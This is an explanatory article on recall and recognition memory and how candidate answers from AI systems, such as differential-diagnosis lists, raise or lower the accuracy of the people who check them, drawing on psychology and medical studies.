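# Recognition, recall and AI-generated candidates: when a suggested answer helps a human checker and when it misleads

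## Recall, recognition and what a candidate changes

People can often recognise a right answer that they could not have produced. Someone trying to remember the word for a young goose may be stuck for a minute, sure they know it, and then agree at once when a friend says "gosling". Psychologists call being stuck in this way a tip-of-the-tongue state. Barry, Ferrer and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Mnemonic factors associated with the tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon* as a temporary failure to retrieve a word that one certainly knows.

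AI systems now propose diagnoses, face matches, answers to factual questions and solutions to problems, and a person decides whether to accept them. These proposals can make people more accurate than they would be alone, but can also make them less accurate, because a wrong proposal may look right and the right answer may be missing from what the system shows.

Recall means producing an answer, from memory or by thinking, without seeing it first. Recognition means judging whether a given answer is right, or picking the right one from a set. On one old account, generate-recognize theory, recall itself includes a recognition step. People can do much better at recognition than at recall. Blake, Nazarian and Castel (2015), in *The Apple of the mind's eye*, asked 85 students to draw the Apple company's logo from memory and then to pick it out of eight versions, which differed in the direction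 of the leaf, the side of the bite and the shape of the bottom. One student drew it perfectly, while 47% picked the right version, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of recognition, since a perfect drawing had to meet fourteen criteria and the eight versions differed in only three features. More than half of the students still failed to pick out a logo that most of them saw every day, and their confidence had almost no correlation with whether they had picked correctly.

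Recognition holds up far better for people one has known for years. Bahrick, Bahrick and Wittlinger (1975), in *Fifty years of memory for names and faces*, tested 392 high school graduates on classmates from their yearbooks, between two weeks and 57 years after graduation. The graduates identified and matched names and faces with about 90% accuracy for at least fifteen years, but their free recall of classmates fell by 60% over 48 years.

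Recognition tests come in two main forms. In yes/no recognition, a person sees one item and accepts or rejects it. In forced choice, a person sees several items at once and has to pick one. A yes/no score depends both on discriminability, which is how well people tell right items from wrong ones, and on how ready they are to say yes. *Recognition Memory* (Yonelinas, Ramey and Riddell, 2022) illustrates this with a hypothetical example in which one group correctly accepts 78% of the pictures it has studied but also accepts 35% of new ones, while another accepts 60% and 10%. These figures alone don't show which group remembers better, because the first may simply be readier to say yes. Forced choice removes that readiness from the score, since people only have to pick whichever item seems strongest.

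A single suggestion from an AI system is in effect a yes/no test. A list of suggestions is closer to a forced-choice test, except that the person can usually reject the whole list, and has to do so when it doesn't contain the right answer.

A candidate is a possible answer that the system shows the person. Coverage is the share of cases in which the right answer is among the candidates. A wrong candidate is a lure, and a strong lure is one that closely resembles the right answer. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) gives the example of a question about France's capital, where "Banana" is easy to dismiss and "London" is harder. Answers that used to be right are also strong lures, at least for language models. Davidson and colleagues taught eight models invented facts and then retrained them on changed versions. The models gave the new answer when they had to produce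 one, but confirmed both the new and the old answers when asked to judge them, so in this case recognition was weaker than recall.

### Generating, verifying and overseeing

In a generate-then-verify process, one party produces candidates and a verifier, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, accepts or rejects them. This helps when judging is easier than producing. For reasoning tasks, *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual explanation: the generator has to discover a whole chain of steps that fits together, while the verifier only has to see whether a given chain holds. A standard example is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and ends where it began. Finding one may take an enormous search, but checking one only requires following the route. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit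 Reward Model?* (2025), researchers trained a small language model that learned to judge such routes without learning to produce them. However good a verifier is, it cannot select an answer that the generator never produced.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Most of the proposed methods, surveyed in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), try to give people something easier to judge than the raw output. Some split a hard question into smaller ones. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human judge assesses the arguments rather than the task itself (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026). These methods are still mostly research proposals. *Comprehension Audits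 to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI lab using such a protocol in production. Nearly all the methods rely on people recognising good work that they could not have done themselves.

### Remembering and checking

There are two quite different ways of recognising that an answer is right. A person who hears "gosling" remembers that this is the word. A person who reads that 8,633 is 89 times 97 has almost certainly never met that fact before, and can confirm it by multiplying. Davidson and colleagues draw a similar line when they separate factual gaps between producing and judging from computational ones. (They add an aesthetic gap, as when people see that a piece of prose is brilliant but could not have written it. There nobody has an agreed test.)

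Laboratory research on recognition memory studies a narrow kind of remembering. Mandler (1980), in *Recognizing*, pointed out that psychologists typically ask whether a person has met an item before in a particular setting, and rarely ask what the item is. In his example, a bus passenger is sure she knows a man's face, but has to think about where she knows him from (work? television?) before she places him as the butcher from the supermarket. Repetition alone can strengthen the initial feeling of familiarity. Mandler cites an experiment in which words from irrelevant instructions later appeared as wrong options in a memory test, and were more familiar because they had been in the instructions. A false claim that an AI system repeats several times may become more familiar in the same way.

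Someone who judges an AI's output may be relying on memory or checking the answer. A doctor who reads a suggested diagnosis may remember a textbook description that fits, or may order a test that could rule the disease out. Psychologists' findings about memory, such as how long it lasts and which lures cause errors, apply to the remembering but don't predict how well the doctor will check. That depends on whether a good test exists, what it costs, and whether the doctor carries it out properly and believes the result.

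People can also score well with a chatbot's help without checking its answers. Bowman and colleagues gave people hard multiple-choice questions and an unreliable chatbot, and the pairs did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when they went beyond one turn of conversation. That would be surprising if the gain came from cross-examining the chatbot. They suggest that part of the gain may come from a simpler strategy, in which people answer what they know and defer to the chatbot on the rest. This works as long as people know things the model does not, but the benefit shrinks as models improve. Looking things up is not a sure remedy, because in one of Recchia and colleagues' own experiments, participants who did online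 research grew more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong.

### How candidates mislead

Anchoring is the influence of an earlier value or answer on a later judgement. A person who has just read an estimate of 900 seats for a theatre will tend to guess higher than one who has read 300, whoever made the estimate. Automation bias arises only when the answer comes from a machine. Recchia and colleagues describe it as a tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee those systems to stay aware of this tendency (European Commission, *Article 14*).

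Both can lead to over-reliance, which means doing worse with a wrong suggestion than with none. Under-reliance means staying wrong despite a correct suggestion. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) measures the two by recording a person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer. People over-rely if they abandon a correct first answer after seeing wrong advice, and under-rely if they keep a wrong one after seeing correct advice.

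Many researchers use a broader definition of over-reliance that counts any acceptance of wrong advice, even by people who were already wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that ten used this broader definition, ten used the narrower one and two used another. Over-reliance rates from different studies may therefore not be comparable. The denominators also vary. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The second figure rose above 10% when two AI systems agreed on the same wrong answer.

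### When candidates help on average

Whether candidates are worth showing depends on how often they include the right answer and on what people do in each case. Write *c* for coverage and *b* for the unaided baseline, the accuracy of the same people on the same task with no candidates. Let *a1* be their accuracy when the candidates include the right answer and *a0* their accuracy when they do not. Average accuracy with candidates is then

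*c* × *a1* + (1 − *c*) × *a0*

and, provided that *a1* is larger than *a0*, this exceeds *b* when

*c* > (*b* − *a0*) / (*a1* − *a0*).

The right-hand side is the break-even coverage. If lures do no harm, so that *a0* equals *b*, the break-even coverage is zero and any coverage helps. If people do no better when shown the right answer than they do alone, it is one or more, and no coverage is enough.

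In an invented example (real values are available from studies of diagnosis), volunteers identify wild plants with an app that lists three possible species. Without the app, they are right 60% of the time. With it, they are right 80% of the time when the list contains the right species and 30% when it does not. The app breaks even when its coverage, the share of lists that contain the right species, is (60 − 30) / (80 − 30), or 60%. Coverage of 70% raises average accuracy to 65%, and coverage of 50% lowers it to 55%.

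Now suppose that half of the volunteers are novices and half are experts, and that each group names the same number of plants.

| | Alone | Right species listed | Right species not listed | With the app, at 70% coverage | Break-even coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 40% | 75% | 25% | 60% | 30% |
| Experts | 80% | 85% | 35% | 70% | 90% |
| Everyone | 60% | 80% | 30% | 65% | 60% |

The average rises by five points, but the experts do ten points worse. If an evaluation reported only the bottom row, its readers would recommend the app to experts, even though it harms them.

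The formula also treats *a1* and *a0* as fixed, but in practice they vary. A longer list raises coverage but adds lures, which may lower *a1*. Volunteers who find that the app is usually right may trust it more, which would raise *a1* and lower *a0*. Accuracy also depends on discriminability, or how well people can tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and not only on how often they follow it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. They can reach 100% accuracy if they override it only when it is wrong, but end up at 33.3% if they override it only when it is right.

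An average of right and wrong answers ignores how much harm each kind of error does. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) describes community health workers in India who use a chatbot. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on training, supervisors and colleagues, and the patient gets the usual care. False acceptance, the approval of a wrong candidate, may lead to the wrong dose. The harm from errors also matters in the plant example. Suppose the volunteers would have named 60% of the plants correctly on their own, whether or not the app listed the right species. Out of 1,000 plants at 70% coverage, they then name 140 more correctly when the species is on the list and 90 fewer when it is not. If they only want a tidy catalogue, that is a gain of 50. If they mean to eat the plants, they would be better off without the app if each extra mistake did a little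 over one and a half times as much harm as an extra correct name did good.

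## Word lists and multiple-choice tests

Showing people the right answer helps because it spares them a search that may fail, according to generate-recognize theory, which John Anderson, Gordon Bower, Walter Kintsch and other psychologists developed around 1970. They proposed that a person trying to recall something first searches memory for possible answers and then decides whether each one is right. Loterre's *generate-recognize theory*, an entry in a scientific thesaurus, describes this decision as a judgement of familiarity. Someone trying to recall the capital of Australia may think of Sydney, reject it, then think of Canberra and accept it. If Canberra never comes to mind, they fail, even if they would have readily accepted it when shown it.

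Let *g* be the chance that the right answer comes to mind, and *r* the chance that the person accepts it once it has. Then

chance of recall = *g* × *r*.

When somebody else supplies the answer, *g* becomes 100% and success depends only on *r*. A person with a *g* of 50% and an *r* of 80% recalls the answer 40% of the time and recognises it 80% of the time.

A candidate answer helps most when people have the answer in memory but can't recall it. In 1966, Tulving and Pearlstone distinguished what is available in memory from what is accessible. Students who had learned lists of words from several categories recalled many more words when they saw the category names, so many of the words they couldn't recall without the names were still in memory. People who never learned the answer can't recognise it, so a candidate helps them only if they can check it in some other way.

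The two steps also seem to draw on different knowledge. McDaniel and Bugg (2008) describe a version of the theory in which knowing how the items on a list relate to one another guides the search, while knowing what is particular to each item helps people tell it from items that were not on the list. In *Relational and item-specific influences on generate-recognize processes in recall*, Guynn, McDaniel and colleagues (2014) separated the two steps by having people produce words and then judge them, and found that different kinds of study affected each step. If this also holds outside the laboratory, someone who is good at coming up with answers may not be good at judging them.

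### Words that people could recall but not recognise

Since *g* cannot be more than 1, the equation implies that recall can never be better than recognition. Endel Tulving, a memory researcher at the University of Toronto, found that it sometimes is.

Tulving (1968), in *When is recall higher than recognition?*, had 16 students learn 48 pairs of words, such as "tooth–ache" and "air–port", until they could give the second word of every pair on two consecutive rounds. They then looked through an alphabetical list of 96 words, half of which they had just learned, and ticked the ones they knew, with no time limit. On average they missed 4.6 of the 48 words, or about 10%, although they had just recalled every one. Tulving attributed this to the cues, because the students had learned to say "port" when they saw "air", but the recognition test showed them "port" alone.

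Tulving and Donald Thomson produced a far larger effect in 1973. Hannon and Craik (2001), in *Encoding specificity revisited*, describe the procedure, which had four steps:

1. People studied pairs of weakly related words, such as "whisky–WATER". They had to learn the word in capitals, and the experimenters told them that the other word might help them later.
2. They saw a new word that was strongly related to the target in a different sense, such as "lake", and wrote down six words that it brought to mind. These often included "water".
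3. They looked through the words they had written and circled any that they had studied in capitals.
4. They saw the original cue, "whisky", and tried to recall the word that went with it.

In the third step, people circled only 24% of the studied words that they had written down. In the fourth, they recalled 63% of the studied words. Someone could write "water", fail to recognize it as a studied word, and then recall it a few minutes later when given "whisky".

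This was a problem for generate-recognize theory, because the experiment made people carry out the two steps in order, and they did badly at the second. Tulving and Thomson explained the result with the encoding specificity principle, which holds that a cue gives access to a memory only if it matches the way the person took the item in. For example, water that one drinks with whisky is not quite the same item as water that one swims in. In 1970, Thomson and Tulving had already found that weak cues helped people recall words they had studied alongside those cues, but strong associates they had not seen while studying did not help. Tulving and Thomson quote a disbelieving reviewer of an earlier paper, who asked whether experimenters could really make no use of everything a person had learned about words before the experiment.

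But a change of meaning explains only part of the failure. Tulving and Thomson found large differences between words. More than half of the people who wrote down "queen" or "bug" recognised it, but nobody recognised "cold" or "light", although at least 13 people had written down each. Hannon and Craik suspected that the poorly recognised words were those whose sense had shifted between the first and second steps. In their first experiment, which used nouns, they varied whether each cue resembled the target (female–WOMAN) or contrasted with it (man–WOMAN). As they expected, people recognised more of the words they had generated when both cues were of the same kind (46% for two similar cues and 53% for two contrasting ones) than when a contrasting cue came first and a similar one second (32%). But when the similar cue came first and the contrasting one second, recognition was again 46%, which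 a shift in meaning does not explain.

Defenders of generate-recognize theory revised it to say that memory holds a separate entry for each sense of a word, so a person who sees "water" may retrieve the wrong one. If so, recognition failures should disappear for words with only one entry. Tulving and Olga Watkins tested words with a single dictionary meaning, such as "cactus" and "handshake", and still found the usual failures. Muter (1984), in *Recognition and Recall of Words with a Single Meaning*, objected that there is more than one kind of cactus, and used surnames instead.

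Muter gave 24 students a sheet of 96 surnames and had them circle those of famous people. Half of the famous names were common, such as Cooper, and half were so rare that they were not in the Toronto telephone directory, such as Kierkegaard. The students then tried to recall the famous surnames from a first name and a description, such as "author of *The Last of the Mohicans*, James Fenimore". They had circled 46% of the common famous names and 47% of the rare ones. But they had failed to circle about 35% of the common names they later recalled, compared with 1.4% of the rare ones. The 1.4% represents two cases in the whole experiment, in which one student missed Atatürk and another missed Curie. A formula that Tulving and Sandor Wiseman had fitted to earlier experiments predicts that the students would have missed about 40% of the rare names they recalled.

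Muter's result is good evidence for the revised theory, although it comes from a single small experiment on names. It is also easy to understand without any theory, because most people know of several Coopers, only one of whom wrote *The Last of the Mohicans*.

More recent work suggests that some of these recalled words are partly lucky guesses. In *Recallable but not recognizable*, Ozubko, Sirianni and colleagues (2021) had students study 24 words and then produce words one at a time, saying after each whether they had studied it. When given a strongly related cue, students said they had not studied 22% of the studied words they produced. Without cues, the figure was 7%, and most students never made this mistake. In a second experiment, students were not asked whether they had studied each word, and they produced as many studied words as before, so the question had not caused the problem.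 Recordings of brain activity indicated that the unrecognised words came to mind because the cue suggested them, not because students remembered studying them. Producing the right word after a strong hint is therefore weaker evidence of memory than it seems.

McDaniel and Bugg still regard the generate-recognize approach as viable, with suitable modifications. The main one is that *r*, for a given person and answer, varies with the context in which the person sees the answer. If an AI system lists only names, showing "Cooper" without mentioning the Mohicans, some users may pass over a name they could have recalled from a one-line description alone.

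### How well people tell right answers from lures

So far *r* has covered only right answers, but people also accept wrong ones, and a person who accepts everything has an *r* of 100%. Signal detection theory covers both kinds of answer. Radar researchers did much of the early work on it, because radar operators had to decide whether a faint blip was an aircraft or noise. Psychologists adopted it in the 1950s.

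In this theory, each item a person judges produces evidence of some strength, such as a feeling of familiarity in a memory test. Right items produce stronger evidence on average than wrong ones, but both vary, so some wrong items feel stronger than some right ones. In the simplest version, the strengths for right and wrong items follow two bell curves of equal width. Discriminability, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The person says yes whenever the strength exceeds a level called the criterion.

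A yes to a right item is a hit, and a yes to a wrong item is a false alarm. With a discriminability of 1 and a criterion halfway between the two centres, a person accepts 69% of right items and 31% of wrong ones. Lowering the criterion half a standard deviation from this midpoint raises these figures to 84% and 50%. Raising it half a standard deviation above the midpoint reduces them to 50% and 16%. The person's ability to tell the items apart is the same in all three cases.

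To work back from the results to discriminability, take the hit rate and the false alarm rate, convert each into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve (the *z* value), and subtract:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate).

Yonelinas and colleagues describe two hypothetical groups, one with 78% hits and 35% false alarms and the other with 60% and 10%. The groups' discriminability is about 1.2 and 1.5, respectively. If the bell curves are a fair description, the second group remembers better and has fewer hits only because it is more cautious. Muter's students circled nearly the same share of famous names in the common and rare sets, but they also circled 14.9% of the common names that belonged to nobody famous and only 5.4% of the rare ones. Discriminability was therefore about 0.9 for common names and 1.5 for rare ones.

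Caution may also explain why Tulving's students missed some of the words in 1968. They wrongly ticked fewer than one new word each on average, so they evidently ticked a word only when they were fairly sure of it. On the same assumptions, a halfway criterion would have cut their misses from 4.6 to about two and added about one false alarm.

#### Where to set the bar

The best criterion depends on how often the candidates are right. Suppose 900 of an AI system's 1,000 answers are right, and a checker with a discriminability of 1 wants to make as few mistakes as possible. The best criterion is then so low that the checker catches only four or five of the 100 wrong answers and rejects about three right ones. A stricter criterion would reject more additional right answers than additional wrong ones. If all errors count equally, accepting almost every answer is the best a checker with such weak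 discriminability can do, even though it looks like automation bias.

If approving a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the best criterion is much stricter. A checker using it would catch about 73 of the wrong answers and reject about 310 of the right ones. Instructions to be more careful can move a checker to this stricter criterion, but they don't improve discriminability. That takes better evidence, more knowledge or a real test of the answer.

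#### Choosing from a list

In forced choice the criterion drops out, and the person is right if the right answer produces more evidence than every lure. With *m* candidates, one of them right, the chance of this is

P(correct) = ∫ φ(*x* − *d′*) Φ(*x*)^(*m* − 1) d*x*.

Here φ(*x* − *d′*) is the height of the right answer's bell curve at strength *x*, Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single lure falls below *x*, and Φ(*x*) raised to the power *m* − 1 is the chance that all the lures do. The integral adds up the product of φ(*x* − *d′*) and that power over every strength the right answer might have.

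| Candidates shown | Guessing | Discriminability of 1 | Discriminability of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| 4 | 25% | 55% | 82% |
| 17 | 6% | 25% | 58% |

A longer list is more likely to include the right answer, but each extra lure is another chance for a wrong answer to look better than the right one. With a discriminability of 1, people who choose from four candidates, with the right answer present 60% of the time, will be right in 33% of cases. If they choose from seventeen and the right answer is always present, they will be right in only 25%. This calculation assumes that all the lures are equally strong and that the list has no order. Real lists often put the most likely candidates first, and the later ones may be easy to dismiss, so lengthening a list usually reduces accuracy by less than this.

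Strong lures also lower discriminability. In *Creating False Memories*, Roediger and McDermott (1995) gave people lists of words that were all related to a word not on the list. One list included "bed", "rest" and "awake", but not "sleep". People recalled the missing word 40% of the time in one experiment and 55% in another, and later recognised it with high confidence. In the second experiment they said yes to such words about as often as to words they had studied, so discriminability for these lures was close to zero. A search engine that picks the faces most similar to a suspect's, or a language model that picks the most plausible answers, tends to select lures of this kind.

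### Lures that people remember

A wrong candidate can also do harm after the person has finished considering it. Multiple-choice tests are a good example because students read several wrong answers for every right one.

In *The positive and negative consequences of multiple choice testing* (Roediger and Marsh, 2005), students read short passages and then answered multiple-choice questions with two, four or six options, on those passages and on others they had not read. Later they took a general knowledge test in which they had to supply the answers themselves and were warned not to guess. They were considerably more likely to answer a question correctly if they had already seen it in multiple-choice form. But the more options they had seen, the smaller this benefit was, and the more often they answered with one of the wrong options from the earlier test. Since the warning should have discouraged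 guessing, the students presumably believed many of these wrong answers.

In *Memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing on immediate and delayed tests*, students took the tests straight after studying and again a week later. The delay reduced both the benefit and the harm of multiple-choice testing, but didn't remove either.

Teachers can still use multiple-choice tests. Marsh, Roediger and colleagues (2007), in *The memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing*, concluded that the benefits outweigh the harm from the false facts students pick up, and Roediger and Karpicke (2006) say the harmful effects of tests are often small compared with the gains. Feedback also helps. Butler and Roediger (2008), in *Feedback enhances the positive effects and reduces the negative effects*, gave students a multiple-choice test on passages they had studied and told some of them the right answers,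 either at once or after a delay. On a later test without options, both feedback groups gave more right answers and fewer of the lures from the first test than students who had received no feedback.

People who check an AI system's candidates are often worse off than these students, because a teacher knows the right answers and can share them. Someone who uses an AI system to settle a question usually has no answer key and, like the students without feedback, may never find out that the candidate they accepted was wrong.

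#### Ease and repetition

Lures stick partly because people misinterpret their own sense of ease. A name they have seen before is easier to read and comes to mind faster, and they may take this as a sign of fame, of truth or of having studied it, depending on what they are trying to judge.

In a 1989 study by Larry Jacoby and colleagues, people read a list of names and learned that none of them belonged to anyone famous. A day later, they were more likely to call these names famous than other obscure names they had not seen. The names still felt familiar, but people had forgotten why. Something similar could happen when a checker correctly rejects a candidate and sees it again the following week. The checker may remember the candidate but forget having rejected it.

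Repetition has a similar effect on belief. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate how likely plausible statements were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. The average rating of statements repeated in every session rose from about 4.2 to about 4.7 on a seven-point scale. The ratings of statements that appeared only once did not rise in this way. The shift was modest, and few students could have been sure about these statements, so they had little knowledge to counter the effect of repetition.

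Even the look of a statement can affect whether people believe it. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true slightly more often, although the colour had nothing to do with whether they were true. Fluent prose is a more serious problem because people have some reason to trust it. A person who writes clearly about a technical subject has often understood it, but a language model writes fluently whether or not its answer is right.

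In signal detection terms, repetition and ease of reading both strengthen an item, whether or not it is right. If they strengthen right and wrong candidates equally, people say yes more often. If they strengthen the wrong ones more, as when an AI system keeps repeating the same error, people also become worse at telling the two apart.

### What people miss when they see part of a list

If the right answer is missing from the list, the person has to recall it, and the candidates on the list can make this harder. In 1968 the psychologist John Brown had people name as many of the 50 American states as they could. Those who had first read the names of 25 states recalled more of those 25 than people who had read nothing, but fewer of the other 25. In the same year Norman Slamecka found that people who heard a list of words, and then got some of them back as reminders, recalled a smaller share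 of the remaining words than people who got no reminders. Psychologists call this effect part-list cueing.

Dewey Rundus offered an explanation in 1973, in which memory works like drawing items from a bag, with stronger items coming out more often. If ten items are equally strong, half of all draws produce one of the last five. If seeing the first five doubles their strength, only a third of draws produce one of the last five (5 out of a total strength of 15). The person keeps drawing items they already have, and stops after enough fruitless draws.

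Another explanation is that people recall a set in their own order, such as the states from west to east, and that a list in a different order disrupts this. If so, they could put the list away and start again in their own order. In some experiments, recall does recover once the experimenter removes the reminders. In others, part of the impairment remains, so hiding a list that someone has already read may not undo all of its effects.

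Part-list cueing matters for the break-even formula because a list that omits the right answer may also make that answer harder to think of. If it does, people who reject every lure will still be less accurate than they would have been without the list. The memory experiments can't show how large this effect is for a doctor whose list of possible diagnoses omits the right one, because they measured how many items people recalled from a known set, not whether someone found the single answer they needed.

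People may also fail to notice that anything is missing. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches, and engineers use it to estimate risks. In *Fault trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with branches for the battery, the fuel system, the ignition and so on, and a last one for "all other problems". People estimated what share of failures belonged under each branch, and on average put 7.8% under the last.

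Other people received a tree with three of the main branches removed. Judging by the first group's estimates, those branches accounted for another 39% of failures, so the share under "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14.0%. People had added only about a sixth of the missing share to that category and spread the rest over the branches they could see. Experienced mechanics also put too little under "all other problems", although they were familiar with omitted systems such as the ignition.

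People may not have forgotten the missing causes. Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued in 1988 that some people may have counted them under the remaining branches, for instance by treating an ignition fault as a battery problem. People may also have reasonably assumed that whoever drew the tree had included the main causes. Users of an AI system could make the same assumption about its list, and an "other" option at the bottom would then do little to correct it.

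Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to the tree made little difference to people's estimates, but that splitting one branch into two led people to give the halves more combined weight than the whole branch. Even a complete list of candidates can have this problem. If an AI system lists two variants of one explanation separately and a rival explanation only once, users may think the first explanation more likely than if it had been a single entry.

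## Lists of possible diagnoses

Before diagnosing a patient with chest pain, a doctor has to think of conditions that could cause it. Doctors call this list a differential diagnosis, and programs that suggest one have existed for decades. A program's list may help when it includes the right diagnosis and do harm when it does not. Researchers in Berlin measured both effects in the same group of people.

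### The Berlin experiment

In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) asked 90 fourth-year medical students to diagnose six simulated patients who were short of breath. One actor played all six, with different make-up and symptoms. For each patient, the students watched a 30-second video and chose from 30 tests, such as a chest X-ray or a recording of heart sounds. They then typed a diagnosis and rated their confidence from 10 to 100.

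Thirty students in a control group did only this. Another 31 were also prompted to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered before deciding. The remaining 29 received the same prompt and an alphabetical list of 17 possible causes of breathlessness. Each student used one list for all six patients, and it included the right diagnosis for three. The researchers made two versions of the list, so that a diagnosis missing from one was on the other, and warned the students that the right answer might not be there.

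| | Control | Prompt only | List without the right diagnosis | List with the right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis right | 49% | 53% | 43% | 75% |
| Right diagnosis in the student's own notes | – | 69% | 66% | 89% |
| Average confidence (10–100) | 59 | 65 | 68 | 73 |
| Time per patient (minutes) | 2:59 | 3:28 | 4:20 | 3:52 |

Students did much better than the control group when the list included the right diagnosis and slightly worse when it did not, but only the improvement was statistically significant.

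The students' notes suggest that the list helped mainly by bringing the right diagnosis to mind. When the list included the right diagnosis, students considered it in 89% of cases, compared with 69% for students who had only the prompt. Once they had considered it, students with the list settled on it about 84% of the time, compared with 77% for those with only the prompt. (These shares assume that students who gave the right diagnosis had also written it down.) Still, in 11% of cases students left the right diagnosis out of their notes even though it was on the list.

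When the list lacked the right diagnosis, students thought of it about as often as students given only the prompt, but then chose it only about 65% of the time. Part-list cueing would have made them think of it less often. They seem instead to have passed it over, perhaps because they took its absence from the list as evidence against it. There were only 87 answers of this kind, though, so the difference may be due to chance.

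The list did not narrow what students considered, since all the groups that kept notes wrote down between three and four diagnoses per patient. A single suggestion may narrow the range. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning* (Staal, Speelman and colleagues, 2022), medical interns read referral letters, some of which suggested one diagnosis. Interns listed 1.9 diagnoses on average when the letter suggested none, and 1.4 or 1.5 when it suggested one, whether or not it was right. Their accuracy did not change significantly.

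Both kinds of list made the Berlin students more confident. Students whose list lacked the right diagnosis were nine points more confident than the control group but no more accurate. Some of the added confidence may come from writing down and ranking diagnoses, because students who were only prompted to do this were also somewhat more confident. The lists did not lead students to order more tests or more relevant ones.

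### Measuring the break-even coverage

These results give a real value for the break-even coverage, the share of lists that must include the right diagnosis if lists are to do no harm on average. Compared with the control group, it is

(49 − 43) / (75 − 43) = 19%,

and compared with the students who had only the prompt, it is

(53 − 43) / (75 − 43) = 31%.

The 31% figure is the better measure of the list's own effect, because the students with lists had also received the prompt. Coverage in the experiment was 50%, well above either figure, and average accuracy with a list was 59%.

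Both figures are rough, because they come from raw averages and the loss from incomplete lists may be due to chance. After adjusting for case difficulty, Kämmer and colleagues estimated a gain of 23 points and a loss of 3 relative to the control group, which would put the break-even coverage at about 12%. But the 95% confidence interval for the effect of an incomplete list ran from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 9. With a gain of 23 points from complete lists, the break-even coverage would be 39% if the loss were 15 points and zero if there were no loss.

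The wrong diagnoses on the Berlin list were probably also weak lures. It was a general list of causes of breathlessness, so many of the 17 can't have fitted the patient. A program that tailors its list to the patient's symptoms will produce stronger lures.

In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) gave 22 physicians at a Japanese university hospital 16 case histories of real patients. The physicians had two minutes per case to read the history and write down up to three diagnoses. Half of them also saw a list of ten diagnoses that an AI system had proposed for each patient. The researchers chose the cases so that half of the lists included the correct diagnosis.

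| | Without the AI's list | With the AI's list |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the list included the right diagnosis | 73% | 84% |
| Cases where it did not | 39% | 31% |
| All cases | 56% | 57% |

None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant. The physicians who saw no lists also did much worse on the cases that the AI system had missed, so these cases were simply harder. The break-even formula, in its basic form, assumes that people working alone do equally well on both kinds of case. The two versions of the list made this roughly true in Berlin, but it will seldom be true of a real AI system. One then has to compare each kind of case with its own baseline. Lists break even when the gain, multiplied by the coverage, equals the loss, multiplied by the share of lists that omit the right diagnosis. This gives

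break-even coverage = loss / (gain + loss).

Harada and colleagues found a gain of about 11 points and a loss of about 8, so the break-even coverage was 41%. Using the overall baseline of 56% would have given 48%, because it would have counted some of the effect of case difficulty as an effect of the lists.

Inexperienced physicians were the most easily misled. In 25% of the answers that interns gave with the AI's list, every diagnosis they wrote down was a wrong one from the list, compared with 9% for fully trained physicians.

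Many programs have had coverage above these break-even values. Riches, Panagioti and colleagues (2016), in *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, pooled earlier studies and found that lists from the program Isabel included the right diagnosis 89% of the time, and lists from the older DXplain 68%. Results varied a good deal between studies, however, and coverage can be lower in practice. *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients* reports that only 50% of the ten-item lists from AI Monshin, a system that takes patients' histories, included the right diagnosis. Physicians who used such lists the way those in Harada and colleagues' study did would gain less than two points on average.

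### Early and late lists

The benefit of a list may also depend on when the doctor sees it. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014), 297 general practitioners (GPs) in England diagnosed nine simulated patients. The GPs read a short introduction to each patient and then asked for whatever information they wanted, and a researcher on the phone selected the answers that appeared on their screens.

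GPs in a control group worked alone and were right 63% of the time. GPs in an early-support group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking their first question, and were right 69% of the time. GPs in a late-support group gave a diagnosis first, then saw the conditions that their questions had not yet ruled out. They could then ask more questions or change their diagnosis, and were right 65% of the time. Only the early list produced a statistically significant improvement.

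The early lists had 17 diagnoses on average and always included the right one, so the trial could not show what happens when a list omits it. Even with the right diagnosis on the list they read at the start, GPs missed it in 31% of cases. The list prevented about a sixth of the errors that GPs made alone, while in Berlin a list with the right diagnosis prevented about half.

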